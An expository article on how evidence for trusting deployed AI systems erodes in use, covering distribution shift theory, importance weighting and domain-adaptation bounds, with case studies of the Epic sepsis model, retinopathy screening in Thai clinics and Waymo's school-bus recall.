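# Risks to trust when AI systems operate in the field

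## What it means to trust an AI system in use

AI systems now issue alerts on hospital wards, drive taxis and answer questions for millions of people. Developers test such a system before it goes into service, and the people who later depend on it rely mostly on those tests. But each test is run at one time, on one set of data, and conditions keep changing afterwards. Hospitals admit different patients, cities rebuild their roads, and a widely used system begins to influence the records its owners use to check it. Researchers who study trust in deployed AI ask how long earlier tests remain a good reason to rely on a system, and how anyone would notice when they no longer are.

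### Trust, trustworthiness and the match between them

Trust is an attitude, which Mayer and colleagues defined in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition. A nurse trusts an alert system in this sense when she skips an extra check on a patient because the system has stayed silent. This counts as trust only if she has something to lose by being wrong.

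Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what someone claims it can do under stated conditions. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call the claimed behaviour a "contract" and insist that people make it explicit, including its context. They give the example of a model that sorts medical samples. It may do well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with features that were rare in that data, even though the contract looks the same in both cases.

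People can trust bad systems and ignore good ones. Warranted trust, which many authors call "calibrated" trust, is reliance that matches the evidence for a system's trustworthiness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that reliance should track what the system can do under the operating conditions its users actually meet.

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. Suppose users trust a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, so these users will often be right. But their trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*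 (2026) repeats the causal condition and notes that researchers typically test it by varying the system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it.

Deployment is similar to that experiment, except that it includes every user and has no control group. The system's real ability changes, but trust based on its brand or an old certificate does not change with it. Users may even rely on it more after a run of satisfactory use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this gap between reliance and ability "calibration debt". Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. A hospital has only test results, and needs to work out what they are evidence for.

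### The claim behind warranted trust

Safety engineers express trust in an AI system as a quantitative claim about its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below some bound, so making a system more reliable is not enough on its own. Such a claim has the form "under conditions D, the system fails at a rate of at most p, with confidence c."

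Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. A sepsis alert model computes a score from the data in a patient's electronic record and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes one such model used at five hospitals over three weeks. Among 1,896 patients, 98 had sepsis. The model caught 91% of those cases and mistakenly flagged 6% of the other patients. These results were close to the model's results before deployment, so test performance can carry over into use.

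If failure means a missed case, the model failed about nine times, since it caught 91% of 98 patients. If those patients count as a random sample, the result supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model misses at most about 16% of sepsis cases among patients like those in these five hospitals during those weeks. This claim is respectable but narrow, because it does not cover later periods such as next winter.

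Small changes in D can change p a lot. The software company Epic Systems reported an area under the curve of 76–83% for its widely used sepsis model. This figure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it; a coin toss gets 50%. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers there tested the model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations and got 63%. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores where the model raised its alert only after a clinician had already intervened. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, reports a similar drop for the Epic model, from 87% to 63% with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only the data from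 before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary interprets this as a sign that the model had learned to pick up on clinicians' suspicions.

The patients stayed the same while the researchers changed what counted as a success and when a prediction had to arrive, so both of these belong in D. The place where the model is used belongs there too. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the same model's performance varied across nine hospitals. The researchers who compared them suggested that the model may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

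### Conditions, frequencies and expected risk

D has two parts that people often confuse. One is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the developers intend the system. The term comes from driving. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that in driving it covers restrictions such as geography, environment and time of day. The European aviation regulator EASA uses the term for AI components in general. For the sepsis model, the ODD might be adult patients on general wards in hospitals with a particular record system.

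The other part is the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of situation occurs. A car's ODD may permit rain, but the profile specifies whether it rains on 5% of trips or half of them, and the car's accident rate depends on that frequency.

Expected risk brings the profile into the arithmetic. Let x be the data on a case, y the true outcome, f(x) the system's output and L the loss that follows, with a missed sepsis case presumably costing more than a false alarm. If P is the distribution of cases in real use, the expected risk is the average loss over P:

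$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for every failure and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is the failure rate. We can estimate it by running the system on n test cases and averaging the losses. As n grows, the average converges to the expected risk under the distribution the test cases came from. If that distribution, Q, is not the one the system encounters in use, a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the risk under Q, which may differ from the risk in use.

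Suppose the alert model errs on 5% of planned-surgery patients and 30% of severely ill patients. In a hospital where 80% of patients are in for planned surgery and the rest are severely ill, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The hospital then cancels some planned operations, and the share of planned-surgery patients falls to 40%. The error rate doubles to 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%, although the model performs on each group exactly as before.

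Sampling from the right profile is hard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the tests must reproduce the real environment, the profile must be accurate, and using the system "randomly" does not sample it. Someone must also judge correctly whether each test succeeded. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the usual ways of benchmarking AI systems do not meet these requirements.

A system can also perform well on average and still be useless for one group. Liebherr and colleagues therefore consider a system trustworthy only if it meets the user's requirements in every scenario within its ODD. This stricter condition is the better ideal, but it requires much more testing, since each scenario needs enough cases of its own. For example, a hospital that sees five transplant patients a month will need a long time to collect enough cases for a tight bound on the system's performance for that group.

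### How operation undermines the claim

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts. Its first COVID-19 patient had arrived a few weeks earlier, and nurses had been reporting too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that, across Michigan and other hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

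D had plainly changed, but it is less clear how. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. If so, the model became worse at judging individual patients. One of them chaired the committee that withdrew the model. Wong and colleagues observe that cancelled operations had left the hospitals with sicker patients, which could by itself explain the higher share of alerts, as in the invented example above. They did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the evidence no longer supported the old value of p, and the hospital had to act before anyone knew which explanation was right.

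A single input can also cause trouble even when D as a whole hasn't changed. Suppose a model built for adults receives the record of a fourteen-year-old whom a crowded hospital has placed on an adult ward. Sepsis develops and presents differently in different populations, and *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review article, concludes that special populations need their own models. Unless the model has a built-in check, it will still score the child on the same scale as everyone else. The claim about adults may still be true, but it doesn't support relying on this child's score.

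The model itself can cause a third kind of trouble. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis patients within the next six hours. Clinicians see a high score and give fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling. The record then contains a high-risk prediction with no event after it. To a reviewer who compares predictions with outcomes, the model appears to overestimate risk, and the effect grows as treatment improves. Using the model has changed the relationship between patient data and outcomes, which is part of D, so the bound from before deployment no longer describes the data that the hospital collects.

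### The functional trustworthiness proposal

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms objected that the draft of the European Union's AI Act demanded a great deal of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They proposed that functional trustworthiness requires a definition of the application as a distribution that can be sampled, minimum performance requirements based on a risk analysis, and a statistically valid test on independent random samples.

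No one can write down a formula for the distribution of all patients, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a procedure in words, precise enough that independent experts would understand it the same way. It would specify, for instance, the X-ray machine and how staff position the patient. For the alert model, the procedure might be to pick a random ward in one of these hospitals, a random day and a random adult patient, and take the record as it stood at eight in the morning.

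The performance requirement starts from residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are applied. Suppose the hospital can accept 3 undetected sepsis cases in 100, and staff on their rounds catch two thirds of the cases the model misses. The model may then miss at most 9 in 100. The five-hospital study above recorded a miss rate of about 9%, but with 98 cases it could not rule out a true rate of 16%, so under these assumptions the study would not be enough evidence to approve the model. The assumption about staff may not hold either, because people who come to rely on alerts may catch fewer cases themselves.

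Nessler and colleagues want test samples to be drawn after training has finished, and they rule out any leak of information about them, even through what the engineers happen to know. They therefore reject fixed test sets for certification. Once a standard set exists and money depends on the result, some knowledge of it will influence training.

The proposal is right to tie each number to a population, which would have exposed the trouble with the Epic model's reported figures early. Its weakness is that populations change over time. Nessler and colleagues expect a test result to hold for future use "under some mild conditions", one of which must be that future cases come from the same distribution. That condition was not mild for a hospital in 2019, because nobody could have drawn a random sample from the wards of April 2020. The researchers concede that differences between the data a system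 learned from and the data it meets in use are an unsolved problem for certification. They also limit the method mainly to "locked" systems, which do not change after assessment. The method is even less suited to chatbots, because users rephrase their prompts until they get what they want, and a random sample of typical first prompts predicts little about the responses they will end up with.

### Why D is hard to write down for learned systems

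With conventional software, engineers specify what the system must do and what they assume about its environment, then build to that specification. They know which inputs matter because they wrote the rules that use them. Developers tend to use machine learning where nobody could write such rules. For example, clinicians can recognise a deteriorating patient without being able to list every sign, so developers train a model on past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby expect specifications to be absent for learned components, and Liebherr and colleagues find that little specification is typically available.

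This is a basic problem for the claim, because D should contain every condition the system's performance depends on, and nobody has a complete list of those conditions for a learned model. Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on which scanner and which technician had produced the image, and skin-image classifiers that are less accurate when surgeons have drawn on the skin. No radiologist would have thought to list "same technicians" as an operating condition. People usually discover such dependencies after something has gone wrong.

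Christensen and colleagues try to derive the ODD from data instead of relying on experts to define it. They argue that even when the range of each parameter is obvious, it can be almost impossible to define beforehand how parameters such as landing speed, weather and visibility constrain one another. Their method places a smooth bump around each recorded operating condition, combines the bumps into a score between 0 and 1, and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if its score passes a threshold. This captures combinations that an expert would miss, but it only works with quantities that somebody chose to record. If the data don't include which scanner produced each image, an image from a new scanner can fall well inside the computed ODD.

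## Distribution shift: when the data change

A hospital that buys a new scanner starts sending its model images unlike those the developers tested it on. This is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the data behind a system's tests and the data the system meets in use. Let P_S be the distribution the test cases came from (the "source") and P_T the distribution in use (the "target"). Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define a shift as any difference between the two:

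$$P_S(x,y)\neq P_T(x,y)$$

Distribution shift covers changes as different as a new scanner and a new disease. To judge how much of its old evidence still applies, a hospital needs to know which part of the distribution has changed.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of each outcome given the input does not:

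$$P_S(x)\neq P_T(x),\qquad P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$$

The invented hospital above that cancelled planned operations went through this kind of shift, provided that a patient with a given record was still as likely to have sepsis as before. The shift matters even though the relationship the model learned still holds, because the model learned it from a limited number of cases, and learned it best where cases were plentiful. If severely ill patients were rare in the training data, the model was probably always poor at judging them, and now the hospital has more of them. Images can shift in a similar way. According to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Thailand's national screening programme for diabetic eye disease used cameras ranging from 2 to 18 megapixels, so a model trained only on sharp images would receive many coarse ones there.

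In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before:

$$P_S(y)\neq P_T(y),\qquad P_S(x\mid y)=P_T(x\mid y)$$

A model that diagnoses influenza from symptoms is exposed to something like label shift every spring. Flu becomes rare, but the people who have it still cough and run fevers as they did in January. For this to be pure label shift, the patients without flu would also need to have the same mix of symptoms as in January.

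In concept shift, the same input comes to mean something different:

$$P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$$

The pandemic changed P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, for sepsis models if, as Finlayson and colleagues wrote, it altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A new definition of the outcome can also change P(y|x), even when the patients stay the same. Epic based its definition of sepsis on billing codes, which a researcher quoted by Michigan Medicine considered imprecise. Relabeling the same records by clinical criteria would change P(y|x) immediately.

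Label shift also changes P(y|x). For example, a fever is weaker evidence of flu when flu is rare. It is therefore clearer to reserve the term "concept shift" for changes in P(y|x) that a new prevalence does not explain. Real changes often mix all three types, and a system can also cause them itself, as with the blood pressure model above.

A hospital can detect covariate shift by checking its inputs, which it has immediately. Concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged, and the hospital can then detect it only from labels, the true outcomes, which arrive late or never.

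### How falling prevalence spoils alerts

Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it leaves 90% of the other patients alone. The prevalence of sepsis then falls from 10% to 2% by pure label shift. For every 1,000 patients, the counts change as follows:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
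| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 50% | 15.5% |

Clinicians call the last row the positive predictive value (PPV). With prevalence π, it is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}$$

The model is the same in both columns, and so are two of the figures most often used to describe it. Its overall accuracy is 90% each time, because it makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 patients (10 missed cases and 90 false alerts, then 2 and 98). The area under the curve also stays the same, because it compares one patient who has the condition with one who does not, however large the two groups are. A hospital that tracked these two figures would see no change, even though its nurses were finding about five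 in six alerts to be false. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review article, therefore calls for sensitivity and PPV at the alert threshold that clinicians will use.

If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can correct the model's risk estimates without retraining. The odds of sepsis for a random patient fell from 1:9 to 1:49, so the hospital multiplies each patient's estimated odds by 9/49, or about 0.18. A patient whose estimated risk was 50% (odds of 1) now has odds of 0.18, or a risk of 15.5%. This works only if the original estimates were accurate and nothing but the prevalence changed.

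### Importance weighting

Evaluators can use a similar correction to carry old test results over to a new population. They count each old test case more heavily if cases like it are more common in the new population, and less heavily if they are rarer. The method, called importance weighting, follows from multiplying and dividing by the same quantity:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}P_T(x,y)\,L(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x,y)\,\frac{P_T(x,y)}{P_S(x,y)}\,L(f(x),y)$$

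The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, with each loss weighted by w = P_T(x,y)/P_S(x,y). Under covariate shift, P(y|x) cancels, which leaves w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x). Evaluators can estimate that ratio from inputs alone. Under label shift, the weight is P_T(y)/P_S(y), each outcome's new frequency divided by its old one. Under concept shift, P(y|x) doesn't cancel, so evaluators need labels from the new setting to estimate the weights.

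Suppose the hospital with the cancelled operations has 100 old test cases. The model got 4 of the 80 planned-surgery patients wrong and 6 of the 20 severely ill patients wrong, so the old error rate is 10%. Planned-surgery patients then fell from 80% to 40% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Severely ill patients rose from 20% to 60%, so each gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted error rate is (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 3)/100 = 20%, which is the correct new rate, and calculating it required no new labels.

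The weighted estimate is less precise. Each mistake on a severely ill patient now moves it by three percentage points instead of one. A common rule of thumb estimates how many equally weighted cases would be about as informative by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 100²/(80 × 0.25 + 20 × 9) = 50, which is half the size of the test set.

Reweighted estimates quickly become less reliable as the overlap between the old and new populations shrinks. If only one of the 100 old cases was a transplant patient and the new ward has 30% transplant patients, that one case gets a weight of 30. The estimated error rate is then 30 percentage points higher if the model was wrong about that patient than if it was right. If the old data contain no transplant patients, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting can provide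 evidence about how the model performs on them.

Evaluators also rarely know the ratios. Counting two patient groups is easy, but a real record may hold hundreds of measurements, and an image has millions of pixels. Liu and colleagues note that writing down the exact distributions of such complex data is often intractable. They describe other ways to choose weights. One method, Just-Train-Twice, trains a simple model, finds the cases it gets wrong and gives those cases more weight when training a second model. The second model may well be more robust, but the weights no longer represent the new population, so a hospital can't use them to estimate the error rate it should expect.

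Another danger is applying the method to the wrong type of shift. A hospital that reweighted its 2019 test cases to match its patients in April 2020 would have got a precise-looking number. But if a fever no longer meant what it had in 2019, the number would have been wrong, and the calculation would not have revealed the error.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied what can be guaranteed about a model in a new setting with few or no labels. Their best-known result, which *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) restates, bounds the error rate in the new setting by a sum of three terms:

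$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here h is the model in use, and H is the set of models the developers could have ended up with, such as all neural networks of a certain design. The first term is the model's error rate in the old setting, which developers can estimate from ordinary tests.

The second term measures how different the two settings look to models in H. Take any two of these models and record how often they disagree with each other in each setting. The term is the largest gap that any pair produces:

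$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=\sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal H}\bigl|P_S[h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)]-P_T[h_1(x)\neq h_2(x)]\bigr|$$

If one pair of models disagrees about 5% of patients in the old hospital and 25% in the new one, and no other pair has a larger gap, the term is 20 percentage points. Calculating it requires no labels, because it compares models only with each other. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that searching through all the pairs can still be hard in practice.

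The third term is the lowest total error that any single model in H can reach across both settings:

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')]$$

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that reaches this minimum. In the new hospital, h can be wrong about a patient only if h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate of disagreement in the old hospital plus the second term. In the old hospital, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate no higher than the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

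λ includes the error rate of h* in the new hospital, which nobody can measure from the patients' records without also knowing their outcomes. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, which makes the second term zero, but they define sepsis differently, so the correct answer differs for 40% of the records. Any model must then be wrong about each of those records in one hospital or the other, and λ is therefore at least 40%. If the hospitals used the same definition, λ could be close to zero, but the unlabelled data would be the same.

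Researchers therefore usually assume that λ is small. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) says that the term is "non-estimable" without target labels and that people assume it to be low when adaptation is possible. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that bounds of this kind inevitably contain such a term. Some later bounds avoid λ itself. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024), for instance, shows how to replace it with the error that one setting's true labelling rule would make in the other. But evaluators can't compute this error without knowing the new setting's labelling rule, so they still need labels.

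The hidden term, λ, also matters for methods that try to correct for a shift. Some train a model to represent old and new data so similarly that the two are hard to distinguish, which makes the second term small. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* warns that such methods implicitly change λ too. A developer could therefore see the second term shrink without knowing that λ, which can't be measured, had grown.

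Even without λ, the guarantee can be weak. With a tested error rate of 5% and the 20-point gap from the example above, it allows an error rate of 25%. A hospital would usually learn more by checking the system on a few hundred of its own patients.

### Retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to the magazine article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a deep learning model that could in principle read an image within ten minutes.

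The model had done well on stored images from Thailand. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that it detected 96.8% of cases of at least moderate disease, compared with 73.4% for the regional human graders. Its specificity was 95.6%, compared with the graders' 98.0%. These figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 images (about 15%), which the model, the graders or both had judged ungradable.

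*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses in 11 Thai clinics worked with the model. The researchers visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses. The nurses sometimes photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The developers designed the model to reject images below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images. Staff told the affected patients to see a specialist on another day, and some nurses lost time trying to retake or edit images. Slow internet connections also delayed screening. Engadget reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, and one nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

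This looks like covariate shift, since the photographs had changed but nothing suggests that the disease had. Because the model checked image quality, the shift led it to refuse images and not, as far as the study reports, to make many wrong diagnoses. Refusals are the better kind of failure, but they still meant that some patients had to take another day off work. The earlier accuracy figures could not have predicted this burden because they excluded ungradable images. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team responded by having eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patient's records, instead of the clinic referring all these patients automatically.

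The model's diagnoses themselves seem to have remained accurate in the clinic. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked every image as a safeguard, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. Clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight.

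Medical chatbots have a similar problem with text. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical issues with 95% accuracy in the lab, but volunteers who asked them for help did worse than with a Google search because of how they wrote their prompts.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the Michigan study, found an area under the curve of only 63%. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, during which the model had computed a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all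 hospitalised patients and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis whom the model identified had not already received timely antibiotics, so it rarely alerted clinicians to a case they were not already treating.

A difference in prevalence can't explain the low area under the curve, because that figure does not depend on prevalence. In a later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest other causes. The model used antibiotics as an input, although clinicians usually order these after they suspect an infection. Its developers had tested it against non-clinical outcome labels, and it may also have generalised poorly to other hospitals. Results elsewhere ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level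 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different kind of model (gradient-boosted trees) and lets each hospital fine-tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. The 2026 study tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting at each one as soon as the new version went live. To compare the sites, the researchers set each alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

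| Health system | Sepsis rate in the analysis | Area under the curve | Specificity | Share of alerts correct | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 6.4% | 85% | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 96% | 20% | 35 |

If the four sites had used an identical model and differed only in how common sepsis was, the area under the curve would have been the same everywhere. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate, but a larger share of its alerts was correct than at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. Wong and colleagues think that the model is better at spotting sepsis that begins before patients arrive, and that the complex patients at large referral hospitals such as Michigan's are harder to judge. The thresholds also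 differ because each site had fine-tuned its own copy of the model. Even so, a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer cases than it expected.

Epic's own tests had given the second version an area under the curve of 83–86%, so this time the developer's figure carried over reasonably well to new hospitals. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, reached only 65–84%. All four sites had fine-tuned the second version locally, so it is unclear how it would do without that step. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The remaining labels depended partly on whether clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. The alerts may have prompted those orders, although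 sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four sites.

Because the study began straight after each launch, it mainly provides evidence about moving a model between hospitals, and little about decay over the years. A rough comparison over time is possible at Michigan, where the first version scored 63% in 2018–19. In the new study, the same version scored at least 65% at all four sites, including Michigan in the winter of 2024–25, after a pandemic and more than five years of changes in care. The two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different mixes of patients, so this doesn't show that the model improved. But there is no sign that the model, which was already weak in 2018, got worse at ranking patients by risk.

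Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without first testing them locally. Some developers do include a local check in the launch. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial run at 12 London screening sites in which the AI did not influence care. The researchers monitored distribution shifts and changes in the recall rate, which is the share of women called back for further tests. They then adjusted the model's thresholds to suit the local environment. They could do this quickly because measuring the recall rate requires no labels.

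A recall or alert rate can also mislead, because it should change when the disease becomes rarer. In the sepsis example with 1,000 patients, alerts fell from 180 to 116 when prevalence dropped. If the hospital lowered its threshold to return to 180 alerts, at least 62 of the 64 extra alerts would be false, because only two cases were still being missed.

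## Situations the designers did not foresee

An unforeseen situation is harder to deal with than a known one that is missing from the test data, because nobody has thought of testing for it. Hospital staff whose test data contain no transplant patients know that such patients exist, so they can collect some of their records and test the model on them.

Splitting the expected risk by situation makes the difference clear. Suppose developers list K kinds of situation. Kind k makes up a share π_k of real use, and the system fails in a fraction r_k of those cases. Everything missing from the list makes up a share π_u, and the system fails in a fraction r_u of it:

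$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k r_k+\pi_u r_u$$

When only the frequencies of situations change, developers can put in the new shares, as with the hospital that cancelled operations. But they have no test cases for estimating r_u, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and they know only that the last term is at most π_u. Statisticians can sometimes estimate π_u from how often new kinds of situation still turn up, but they cannot estimate from this how the system will behave in those situations.

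Unforeseen situations matter for a large fleet even when they are very rare. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that one company's driverless taxis were covering more than 2 million miles a week in 2025. At that rate, a situation that arises once in 10 million miles would come up about every five weeks, while someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in a thousand years.

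### The four scenario classes of ISO 21448

A car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, covers these hazards, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. Under ISO 21448, a hazard arises when a weakness in the design meets a condition that triggers it. For example, a camera system may be poor at recognising pedestrians against a low sun, which becomes dangerous when the car drives west near sunset. The weakness can also lie in the specification, if the engineers never decided what the car should do in a particular situation.

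The standard sorts driving scenarios into four classes:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers have identified the scenario, and the car handles it safely | Engineers have identified the scenario, and the car may behave dangerously in it |
| Unknown | Nobody has identified the scenario, but the car would handle it safely | Nobody has identified the scenario, and the car may behave dangerously in it |

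When engineers know about a hazardous scenario, they change the design or exclude the conditions from the car's operational design domain (ODD), then test whether the car behaves safely. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because someone has to find them first. Engineers study past accidents, simulate random combinations of road layout, weather and traffic, and drive long distances on public roads in the hope of encountering new scenarios. Once they find one, they can address it like any other known scenario. The developer continues the search after release by monitoring the cars in service.

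Nobody can list the scenarios that remain in the unknown hazardous class, so under ISO 21448, developers argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, for instance because test cars have covered a preset distance without behaving dangerously. The class is also likely to be large, because rules that are sensible individually can conflict when combined. A car with 100 rules for particular circumstances has 4,950 pairs of rules that might interfere, and 161,700 groups of three.

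A scenario's class also depends on the software version. An update can make the car behave dangerously in a scenario it used to handle well, and then the engineers' list is wrong even though no one has encountered a new situation.

### Stopped school buses

This happened to Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo owns all its taxis, so it can usually carry out a "recall" by updating their software remotely. It must still file a report with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that includes its account of what went wrong.

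In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to the combination of a software update and existing features meant to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. The features had caused no such trouble before the update, which Waymo released on 20 August and deployed broadly in mid-September. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

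The car detected the bus and at first responded to it correctly. Stopped school buses are common enough that traffic law has a rule for them. Nobody foresaw that a change to the prediction method would make one reasonable rule (don't block a bus) conflict with another (stay stopped for it).

Waymo later identified a case on 22 September as the first. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student who had just walked in front of the car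 was still crossing the road.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". But BGR reported that the Austin district had already recorded at least five more violations after the update. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so.

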